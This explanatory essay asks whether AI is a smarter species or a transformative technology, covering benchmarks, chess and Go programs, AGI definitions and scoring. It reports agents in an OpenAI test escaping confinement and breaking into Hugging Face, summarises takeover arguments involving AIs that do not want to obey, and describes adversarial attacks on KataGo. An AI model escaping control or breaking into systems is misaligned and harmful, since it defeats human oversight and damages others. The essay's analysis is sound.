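# Is Advanced AI a Smarter Species or a New Industrial Revolution? What Superhuman Performance Implies and How Large a Change Experts Expect

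## What is being claimed when AI is called a smarter species?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work for which people use their minds, such as translating a letter, planning a route or proving a theorem. Much of the recent progress has come from language models, which are programs trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next word. Companies then train these models further to answer questions and follow instructions, and offer the result as a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. Developers can also build an AI agent by connecting a language model to tools, such as a web browser and a command line, and letting it pursue a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. AI systems now outperform skilled people at many tasks, and the scientists who study them disagree about what kind of thing these systems are.

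Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for early work on neural networks (the kind of program behind language models), thinks AI developers are making beings. He told The Guardian in October 2026 that they are beings of a different kind and that society had only a couple of years to adapt, according to Infobae's Spanish-language report, *El ‘padrino de la IA’ advierte sobre el desarrollo de esta tecnología* (2026). Fortune editor Nick Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, quotes him as expecting AI to become "much more intelligent than us".

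In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They object to treating it as "akin to a separate species". The word "normal" misleads some readers. Narayanan and Kapoor also apply it to electricity and the internet, which both changed a great deal. In their newsletter of the same name, they later conceded that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. Their point was that people should treat AI like other powerful technologies with uses across the economy.

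How people describe AI affects how they interpret events. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their confinement and broke into the machine-learning company Hugging Face. In Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*, Hinton lists this among things that used to be science fiction. Infobae reports that some technologists saw the episode as an early sign of what is coming, while others accused the critics of attributing human traits to systems that only follow instructions.

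Part of the disagreement is also about what to do, which measurements of AI systems cannot settle alone. Narayanan and Kapoor present their thesis as a description of current AI, a prediction and a prescription. Hinton, who speaks of AI systems as beings, likewise urges companies to make them care about people.

### The history of the idea

The idea that machines might succeed people is older than the computer. In 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, the English writer Samuel Butler published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in a New Zealand newspaper. He argued that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants ever had, and that people would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Butler was thinking of clocks and steam-driven machinery. Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, applied the idea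 to thinking machines in a 1951 talk. He said that once such machines existed, they would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, described how machines could keep improving. He argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better successor.

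The rival description also has a long history. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) point out in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* that the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, also in 1965, foresaw machines that could replace people in any function of an organisation, and discussed the consequences in purely economic terms.

### Four claims in one phrase

Someone who calls AI a smarter species is asserting at least four things:

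1. AI systems beat people at tasks.
2. AI systems are therefore smarter than people in general.
3. AI systems form something like a species.
4. AI systems will take the position that humans hold now.

People easily confuse these claims in conversation. According to Lichtenberg, Hinton guessed at a conference in New York in May 2026 that AI would become much more intelligent than people. He pointed to the latest results in mathematics and to chess and Go, where he thinks no person will ever beat the machines again. These examples are evidence of how well AI does particular tasks. His conclusion about intelligence may well be right, but it needs a further argument, and each later claim on the list needs another.

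The claim that AI **beats people at tasks** is the easiest of the four to check, provided someone has fixed the task, the measure and the conditions. Researchers usually do this with a benchmark, a set of problems with a scoring rule that lets them compare systems with each other and with people. A good score establishes superiority only on those problems under those conditions. Narayanan and Kapoor are pessimistic about how far it extends beyond them. They argue that the easier a task is to put into a benchmark, the less it tends to resemble the complicated, context-bound work of a profession.

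**General intelligence** is the ability to perform well, and to learn to perform well, across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a survey of experts, distinguishes narrow systems, built for one task or class of tasks, from broadly capable ones, in which a single algorithm handles a wide variety of tasks. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and similar board games by playing against itself, plays far better than any human but cannot help someone prepare a tax return. A language model is much broader, but breadth is a matter of degree, and a system can cover many subjects while remaining poor at some of them.

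The usual name for the far end of that range is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly a system that matches skilled people across nearly all cognitive work, but people don't agree on a precise definition. Holden Karnofsky, then head of a large grant-making organisation, compared several in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Wikipedia's definition required a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can. "High-level machine intelligence", a related term used in expert surveys, was much less demanding, requiring only that a machine could do most human professions as well as a typical human. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss an economic definition, a unified system that can do all economically valuable tasks. The difficulty they see is that once machines take over a task, its value tends to fall and people move to other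 work, which changes the list of valuable tasks. A claim that AGI has arrived, or will arrive by some year, therefore means little unless the speaker says which definition applies.

Superintelligence is a more advanced stage still. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Karnofsky quotes, reserves the word for an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Hinton defines it more loosely, telling The Guardian that it simply "means smarter than people". He was criticizing President Trump, who wants to rename AI "superintelligence", and Common Dreams quotes his objection that calling a system smarter than people does not make it so. The remark shows that Hinton's own claim about much smarter beings is a forecast. Failures by today's systems at easy tasks count against that forecast only if there is reason to think the failures will last.

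Narayanan and Kapoor reject the comparison between AI and a smarter species. They argue that intelligence is not well defined as a scale for ranking species, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI. The result therefore depends on whether the people being compared with AI can use it themselves. An unaided person loses to a chess program, but a person using the program does no worse than the program alone. They concede that at chess the person can hardly improve on the program and might as well defer to it. They expect few real-world tasks to be like chess, a prediction that can be tested and that matters more to the dispute than the choice of words.

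**Forming a species.** Even if someone demonstrated that AI was superior at every task, that would not show that it is a species. The word "species" suggests a population whose members reproduce, inherit traits and perhaps have interests of their own, and a program could be brilliant without any of that. Hinton's own word, "beings", suggests an inner life or at least a character. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputes this. In the rebuttal that Lichtenberg reports, Marcus calls language models "interactive fiction" trained to predict the language of actual beings. His objection does not depend on disputing any of the benchmark scores that Hinton cites.

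Calling AI a smarter species can be a claim about power, that AI will take the position humans now hold. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* sets out the reasoning ("x-risk" is existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or to its whole future). The argument is that humans control the world in conflicts with other animals mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities, so if another "species" appears with abilities superior to theirs, humans will lose control over the future. It holds that AI will be that species.

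The same page lists the awkward case of a calculator, which is better at sums than every human being but dominates no one. Some abilities must therefore matter more than others, and anyone making the argument has to say which. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, in a 2020 version that AI Impacts quotes, specifies the types of tasks by which people maintain their control, and adds the condition that the systems do not want to obey. His version is narrower and, to that extent, stronger. It could hold for systems that are bad at many things and that no biologist would call a species, as long as they were better than people at the tasks that keep people in control.

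Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely, but they think people can prevent capability from turning into power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Hinton regards a loss of control as a serious possibility. Higher test scores would do little to settle this disagreement, since both sides already expect them.

### The size of the change is a further question

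None of the four claims is about how much the world will change. Steam engines transformed economies without having any intelligence, and AI could do the same even if it is plainly a tool and not a being.

Economists call tools with that kind of reach general-purpose technologies. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described them in 1995 as technologies that spread through most of the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions in the industries that use them. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use a similar, later definition by Richard Lipsey and his co-authors, and give the steam engine, electricity, semiconductors and computers as examples. Nuclear weapons are not in this category because they have so few uses, even though they permanently changed war and diplomacy.

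"Transformative AI" sets a higher bar. Karnofsky introduced the term for AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves much to judgement, he added a second definition, which a system can meet in any of three ways:

- It can do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
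- It can perform, unaided and at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or more than half of the world's wages.
- It can itself be the main driver of such a transition, as a surveillance system or an autonomous weapon might be.

He noted that neither definition strictly implies the other. The wages test concerns what systems can do, so a system could pass it before any revolution happened. *Forecasting Transformative AI* uses another threshold, AI that significantly transforms society by replacing humans in at least half of economically useful work.

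Karnofsky's definitions of the concept leave aside questions about minds and allow for systems that have no consciousness or emotions and lack many human abilities. For example, an AI that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments to test them might speed up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did, even if it could do nothing else. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone extend the point to collections of systems. Many separate services, each limited to its own job, might together do most of the work that people now do for pay, even if none of them had human-level intelligence.

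People also use "transformative" for much smaller changes. Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky ran, published a note to stress that it meant an extremely large change, and to distinguish this from ordinary talk of transformative technologies or a "4th industrial revolution". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone tried to sort the usages into three levels. At all three, the change is practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. The levels differ in how much of life the change affects and how extreme it is.

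| Level | Kind of change | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Mainly in one domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons in warfare |
| Transformative AI | In most important aspects of life and society, typically with a pervasive rise in productivity | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative AI | Equally broad, and extreme enough to alter radically the measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

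Karnofsky's "transformative AI" corresponds to the bottom row of the table, while the same phrase in the middle row refers to a smaller change. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), a paper on a strategy game called Intelligence Rising, suggests that the text- and image-producing AI of 2024 was already beginning to show change of the middle kind, and associates the radical kind with much more advanced systems such as AGI. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about AI in 2024 and still disagree about whether transformative AI had begun.

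Conversely, even human-level AI might not change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone expect some critics to doubt that it could do so by itself, and they find no consensus that any single technology has ever caused a change that large. Such changes seem to have come from clusters of technologies together with other changes in society. They add that AI may be an exception, because it is less a single technology than a method that produces a cluster of them.

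## Does beating people at one task make a machine smarter than people?

People were drawing conclusions about intelligence from chess long before any computer played it well, so the step from "better at a task" to "smarter" can be checked against history. According to Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, Simon said in 1957 that a digital computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. For this question, his error about the date matters less than what people thought the winning program would be like.

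In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have to be generally intelligent, and would have a temperament too. If someone proposed a game, it might answer, "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." The computer scientist Ernest Davis recalls in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that he found this far-fetched even in 1979, though he acknowledges that hindsight may make him remember being more skeptical than he was.

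### Deep Blue

In February 1996 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue won a single game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. An essay in Time called the event "species-defining". Kasparov went on to win that match, but in May 1997 he lost the rematch to an improved version by 3½ to 2½. Friedel (2026), who was on Kasparov's team, writes in *Kasparov on machine intelligence* that this was the first time a machine had beaten a world champion in standard tournament play.

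Deep Blue won by searching. For each move it could make, the program worked through the opponent's possible replies, its own answers to those replies, and so on for many moves ahead. It scored the positions at the ends of these lines with a formula that IBM's engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters. It then played the move that led to the best score, assuming the opponent always made the best reply. Specialised chips let it examine 200 million positions a second, while *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) puts Kasparov's rate at two positions a second.

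Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess. Davis, writing after the 1996 match, points out that it couldn't even answer elementary questions about the game, such as whether a bishop on a black square will ever stand on a white one. (It won't, because bishops move diagonally.) Deep Blue had no means of taking in this question, which a child who had learned the rules a week earlier could answer.

"I used to think chess required thought," Hofstadter said in 1996, as The Spokesman-Review reported. "Now, I realize it doesn't." Later, in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he grants that Deep Blue plays very good chess but asks "so what?" He argues that its play explains nothing about how Kasparov understands a chessboard.

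In the three decades since, chess programs have become far stronger but no broader, contrary to Hofstadter's prediction. Friedel puts them at about 3600 on the Elo scale, the rating system for chess players, on which no human has reached 2900. The programs that did learn to talk about poetry were language models, which came from a different line of research. Hofstadter's prediction failed for them too, since the early ones could discuss a sonnet fluently while making illegal moves at chess.

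### AlphaGo and AlphaFold

After 1997, the board game Go became the test that people thought would require something closer to human judgement. A typical position allows about 250 moves, compared with about 35 in chess, so searching every sequence of moves quickly becomes impractical, and nobody had found a good formula for scoring a position. AlphaGo, built by Google DeepMind, used neural networks to address both problems. One network learned to suggest promising moves, at first from records of games between strong human players. Another learned to estimate which side would win from a given position. The program improved further by playing against itself, and during a game it searched only the sequences of moves that the networks rated as promising. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one.

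AlphaGo supports the inference better than Deep Blue does, because nobody had written its knowledge of good play by hand. Its successor, AlphaZero, used the same learning procedure for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. But the researchers had to train a separate network for each game, and a network trained on Go couldn't play chess.

AlphaFold, another DeepMind system, shows the same thing outside games. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. In a 2020 contest, the organisers compared its predictions with structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published, and many came close to the accuracy of the measurements. Two of its developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The achievement is far more useful than a win at chess, but it hardly makes sense as a contest between human and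 machine minds, because people had never been much good at predicting these shapes by thinking. They determined them with X-rays and other laboratory methods, often over months or years.

### How superhuman Go programs lose to weak players

Go also provides the best evidence on what it means to call a program "superhuman". In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo, a free program with the same basic design as AlphaZero. KataGo was the strongest Go program available for download at the time.

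They did so by training an opponent, which they call an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. Go programs usually learn by playing against themselves, but the adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. The researchers let it run KataGo's network on any position, as anyone with a copy of the program could, but gave it no access to the network's internal values. On the board it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

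The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo with the search switched off, by exploiting a flaw in how KataGo decided when to stop playing. Wang and colleagues fixed the flaw and trained a new adversary. It won all 1,048 games against the patched program without search, and 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo ran 4,096 steps of search before each move, a setting at which the researchers judge KataGo to be much stronger than the best humans. KataGo lost less often with more search, but at ten million steps a move, which take over an hour on a powerful home computer, the original KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

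The adversary plays badly, and human amateurs beat it. It wins because KataGo makes a gross mistake about one unusual kind of formation that a person would not make. For most of such a game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the disaster. KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary, so no single ranking from weaker to stronger can fit them all.

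People can exploit the weakness too. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. The expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would expect to beat anybody.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions that showed the weakness. The old adversary's win rate fell to zero when the retrained program used even a little search, but after further training the adversary won 47% of games against it at 4,096 search steps. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested that defence and two others by training new adversaries against each program. The second defence was nine rounds of training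 in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. The third was a new program built around a different type of neural network, in case the old type was causing the weakness.

| Defence | Games won by the new adversary, with the defender at 65,536 search steps a move |
|---|---|
| Practice from hand-picked positions (May 2024 version of KataGo) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
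| A different type of neural network | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. One newly trained adversary beat the program that had been through nine rounds in 81% of games at 512 search steps, but in only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that protecting a program against any one fixed attack took fairly few resources, but they couldn't stop the next variation, even when it looked to human players like almost the same trick.

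KataGo is still far better than any person against opponents who play normal Go, so "superhuman" describes its average performance but not its worst. The comparison is also somewhat unfair, since nobody can make a fixed copy of a human champion and train against it for months, and a search like that might reveal strange weaknesses in people too. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Still, Tseng and colleagues note that amateurs easily learn to handle these formations, and that none of the defended programs was as robust as a human. A person who played at KataGo's level would certainly understand the formations, but KataGo reached that level without understanding them.

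### Why the inference fails

It is reasonable to infer general ability from a person's skill at chess. Nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it very well must have learned it, using abilities that would also help with many other things. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) argues that skill is informative because of this assumption, which doesn't hold for a machine that got its skill some other way. Developers can produce as much skill as they like at a given task by building in their own knowledge or supplying practically unlimited practice. We may then learn a lot about the developers from the program's skill, but very little about what the program could do with a new problem.

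Humans need general intelligence to play chess. Inferring that a machine is smarter than people because it beats them at chess requires the much stronger premise that any chess player needs general intelligence, and Deep Blue proved that premise false.

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, which is why he favours tests of learning new tasks. He agrees that performance is the right measure when the task itself is the goal. Someone who needs a protein's shape, for example, has no reason to care how efficiently the program learned to predict it. But performance on one task is the wrong measure for predicting how a system will do on others, and calling a machine "smarter than people" is that kind of prediction.

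A related mistake is to treat each success as progress towards general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, a term he borrowed from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. It assumes that AI research has been "inching along a continuum" that ends in real intelligence, so that any improvement, however trivial, brings AI closer to it. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

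In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) describes four fallacies that she thinks make AI researchers overconfident. The first is treating success at a narrow task as a step toward general intelligence. She cites descriptions of Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, of IBM's quiz-playing program Watson as a first step into a new era of computing, and of the language model GPT-3 as a step toward general intelligence. Like Dreyfus, she thinks the obstacle people keep overlooking is common sense.

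Of her examples, Deep Blue and Watson led to little that was more general. GPT-3's successors are today's chatbots, which can do far more than it could, so calling it a step toward more general AI looks fairly sensible in hindsight. It is still a fallacy to treat an early success as proof that more general systems will follow, even though they sometimes do. In both 1997 and 2020, people had to judge this from how the system worked and what else it could do, because the headline result wasn't enough evidence.

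Intuition also misleads people because they judge a task's difficulty by how hard they find it themselves. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to get computers to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. He explained this pattern, now known as Moravec's paradox, by evolution. Human brains carry the results of about a billion years of experience in sensing the world and surviving in it, which people use unconsciously. Deliberate reasoning, which he called "the thinnest veneer of human thought", is recent, and it feels hard because people are relatively bad at it.

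Mitchell applies this to AlphaGo. DeepMind's researchers had called Go one of "the most challenging of domains", and she asks for whom it was challenging. Gary Marcus had suggested that charades, which children play at parties, would be harder for a machine because it takes acting, language and a sense of what other people are thinking.

Kasparov himself now makes Moravec's point. In the 2026 interview that Friedel excerpts, he says that chess turned out to be relatively easy for machines, while walking, recognising a face and picking up an object were extraordinarily difficult to automate. Moravec's paradox doesn't guarantee that any particular task will stay hard, and phones have for years unlocked by recognising their owner's face. But it is a reason to distrust human intuition about which tasks are hard for machines, and it explains why the contests that attract attention are poor evidence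 that a machine is smarter than people. People chose chess and Go as tests of intelligence because, among people, only the clever seemed to play them well.

### How much a win should change one's mind

A win is still some evidence of general intelligence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a new machine is generally intelligent and a 90% chance that it is narrow. A general machine would have a 90% chance of beating the champion at some game, and a narrow one would have a 30% chance. If the machine wins, the probability that it is generally intelligent rises from 10% to 25%.

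Imagine a thousand such machines. A hundred are general, and 90 of those win. The other 900 are narrow, and 270 of those win. That makes 360 winners, of which 90 are general:

(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 0.09 ÷ 0.36 = 25%

So on these numbers, the win should raise the estimate from 10% to 25%. That is a real change, but three out of four winners are still narrow.

How much a win raises the estimate depends mostly on the 30%, the chance that a narrow machine wins. If that chance were 1%, the same win would raise the estimate to 91%, and it would be reasonable to conclude that the champion was generally intelligent. Hofstadter thought in 1979 that the chance was close to zero. His reasoning was sound, but he badly underestimated what narrow methods could do. If narrow machines win 90% of the time, as they would at chess today, a win leaves the estimate at 10%, where it began.

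A 90% chance of winning also seems generous for a general machine, since nearly all human beings have general intelligence and nearly all of them would lose to Kasparov. If the chance were 30%, the same as for narrow machines, the win would again be no evidence of general intelligence.

### The complaint about moving goalposts

Many AI researchers find this line of argument exasperating. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field whom Chollet quotes, complained that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as playing good checkers, "there was a chorus of critics to say, 'that's not thinking'". If critics stop counting each task as evidence of intelligence once a machine masters it, no machine can ever qualify as intelligent. Hofstadter's 1996 remark looks like a clear example, because he stopped believing that chess required thought once a computer played it well.

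The complaint is fair against some critics. After the 1997 match, many commentators said that Deep Blue showed no intelligence because it only searched "blindly" through millions of moves. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (1997) disagreed in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, writing that to say Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess is like saying that an aeroplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings. He argued that any real explanation of intelligence will have to build it out of small operations that are not themselves intelligent. This applies to brains too, since no single neuron is intelligent. Grandmasters aren't aware of searching through 200 million positions a second, but they are unaware of most of what goes on in their heads. A critic who rejects a machine as soon as its workings are visible would have to reject people too, once someone explained how they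 work.

McDermott's own reason for calling Deep Blue unintelligent was that it was so narrow. It couldn't recognise a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won. The complaint doesn't apply to this reason, because anyone can test for breadth, and a machine could turn out to have it. He settled on calling the program "a little bit" intelligent, which seems about right.

Chollet rejects the complaint more firmly. He thinks it confuses the process of intelligence with its product. The people who built a chess champion used their intelligence to do it, and the program is the product. The calculation above gives critics a further defence. Once someone discovers that a narrow method can win at chess, a narrow machine is more likely to win, so a win is weaker evidence. A reasonable person should then revise the test, provided they also admit, as Hofstadter did, that they were wrong about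 the task.

Critics can fully answer the complaint by committing to a test before they know the result. That happened with the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense that the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed around 2010. A typical item reads, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large." The program has to say what is too large. Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase, and getting both right seems to require some knowledge of trophies and suitcases. In a 2016 competition, no program did much better than chance. By November 2019, one had reached 90% on the standard set of questions.

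Yet Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, concluded that solving these puzzles is no substitute for common-sense reasoning, let alone for intelligence. Several researchers had raised the same doubt years earlier, when no program was close to passing. The conclusion therefore doesn't seem to be another case of moving the goalposts, even though some of the 2022 team had helped to create the test. Hofstadter wrote to Davis in February 2011 that engineers would find ultra-clever techniques for winning the challenge "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". In 2012, Craig Boutilier asked the test's designers whether success alone would convince them that a system was intelligent.

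Anyone who proposes a test of machine intelligence, or plans to dismiss its result, should first answer Boutilier's question. Still, this case doesn't entirely support the sceptics. The programs that beat the challenge were early language models with extra training on similar puzzles, and the same family of models later produced chatbots with a wide range of abilities. Treating the 2019 result as weak evidence of something more general would have been closer to the truth than calling it a trick.

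## Does beating people at many tasks show general intelligence?

Deep Blue was easy to dismiss as evidence of general intelligence because it could only play chess. Language models can write essays, translate, program and prove theorems, and they beat most people at many of the tasks researchers test them on, which is much stronger evidence. But nobody can test a system on everything, so anyone who wants a single judgement has to decide which tasks to count, which people to compare the system with, and whether a brilliant result on one task can make up for a failure on another. Researchers have made these choices differently, so the same model can look close to human level on one scale and far from it on another.

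### Measuring breadth

In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) sort AI systems into a grid with separate axes for how well a system performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. The narrow column is for systems with one clearly defined job or set of jobs, and the general column is for systems that handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

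| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | Siri, Watson | None |
| Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, image generators | None |
| Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
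| Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaZero, AlphaFold | None |

A general system is placed at a level only if it meets that level's standard on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 the leading chatbots could write short essays and simple programs about as well as a typical skilled adult, but they were much weaker at mathematics and at getting facts right. Morris and colleagues therefore put them at the lowest level, "Emerging AGI". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) write in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that systems from around 2024 still reached only that level on the same scale. Morris and colleagues think the next level, "Competent AGI", best matches what most earlier writers meant by AGI.

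Some researchers think breadth alone is enough for general intelligence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the best chatbots already were AGI because they could discuss many topics in several languages and pick up a new task from a few examples. Morris and colleagues reply that a model that can do mathematics, but not reliably, isn't yet general in the sense that matters. This seems right when the question is whether machines are smarter than people, since a system that attempts everything but gets much of it wrong hasn't outperformed them.

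The grid is hard to apply because there is no agreed set of tasks to test against, and Morris and colleagues call their own placements approximate. It also has only two columns, so a system either has generality or lacks it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to this and propose five levels of generality, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts.

Other people now use the same labels but apply different standards. On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived", referring to OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. Gary Marcus answered that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". The consultancy Forrester sided with Huang in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, rating Astra a "competent AGI". By Forrester's criteria, a competent AGI works effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. Morris and colleagues set a much higher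 standard, requiring it to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks.

Not all such disputes are about definitions, however. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models under human direction, concludes that people with similar training who look at the same data often disagree even when they share a definition.

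### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a numerical score for general intelligence in AI. It defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill in each. The score covers ten broad abilities, each weighted 10%, from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from over a century of test results. The paper assesses two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, on tasks like those in human intelligence tests.

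| Ability (each worth 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

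Most of the tasks that GPT-5 failed are easy for people. The tests of long-term memory storage include recalling a shopping list mentioned earlier in the day, applying a formatting rule learned the week before, and naming the topic of yesterday's conversation. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but zero on these tasks. It also scored zero on avoiding invented facts, which is part of retrieving memories.

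The scale stops at the level of a highly proficient adult. A model that could do a school calculus problem and a model that could settle famous conjectures would both get 10% for mathematics. The total therefore measures how many human abilities a system has covered, not how far it exceeds people in any of them. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this difference. In their view, today's systems cover less ground than an educated person but are "far smarter" at certain tasks.

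In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. The definition's website lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so there is no official figure for 2026 models. Their scores would surely be higher than 57%, at least on reasoning about new problems.

Whether to add the ten scores up at all is another matter. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a plain average lets strength in one ability hide the complete absence of another. The proposed alternative is a family of averages:

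M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores on the ten abilities, each between 0 and 1. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, the weakest abilities count for more. At 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes the tenth root. At −1 it becomes the harmonic mean, which gives low scores even more weight. Fourati averages the results for all values of p between −1 and 1. GPT-5 then scores 24% and GPT-4 7%.

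The exact figure of 24% deserves little weight. One of GPT-5's ten scores is zero, which makes their geometric mean zero whatever the other nine are. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with 0.0001%, which raises GPT-5's geometric mean to 16%. Replacing them with 0.1%, which also represents practically no ability, gives about 31%, nearly twice as much. Fourati also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's score on a hard reasoning test, but two percentages on unrelated scales can easily be close by chance.

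The complaint behind the formula is sound, though, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept it. They write that a system with a total score of 90% and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose reporting a profile of abilities instead of a single total. This Google DeepMind group, which includes several people who worked on the grid of levels, has its own list of ten faculties, including attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (awareness and control of one's own thinking). They would give the same tasks under the same conditions to AI systems and a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school, then report the share of people each system beat on each faculty. So far they have drawn such profiles only for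 imaginary systems. They think good tests exist for some faculties, but see large gaps in the tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

Unlike either of the earlier comparisons, Morris and colleagues compare a system with people who have the relevant skill. The choice matters because a program could translate Finnish better than 99% of a representative sample of American adults and still be worse than every professional translator, since hardly anyone in the sample knows Finnish.

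### A common factor

Psychologists faced a similar problem in studying people. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. He proposed that the pattern came from a single underlying quantity, which he called *g* for general intelligence.

Factor analysis, the method that grew out of this, is used to find a small number of hidden quantities that could account for many scores. Suppose a table has a row for each person and a column for each test. If all the columns rise and fall together, one number per person is enough to reconstruct most of the table. If the tests fall into two unrelated groups, it takes two numbers per person. Principal component analysis, a related method, measures how much of the variation in the table the best single number can capture. For human test scores,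 that is typically 40–60%.

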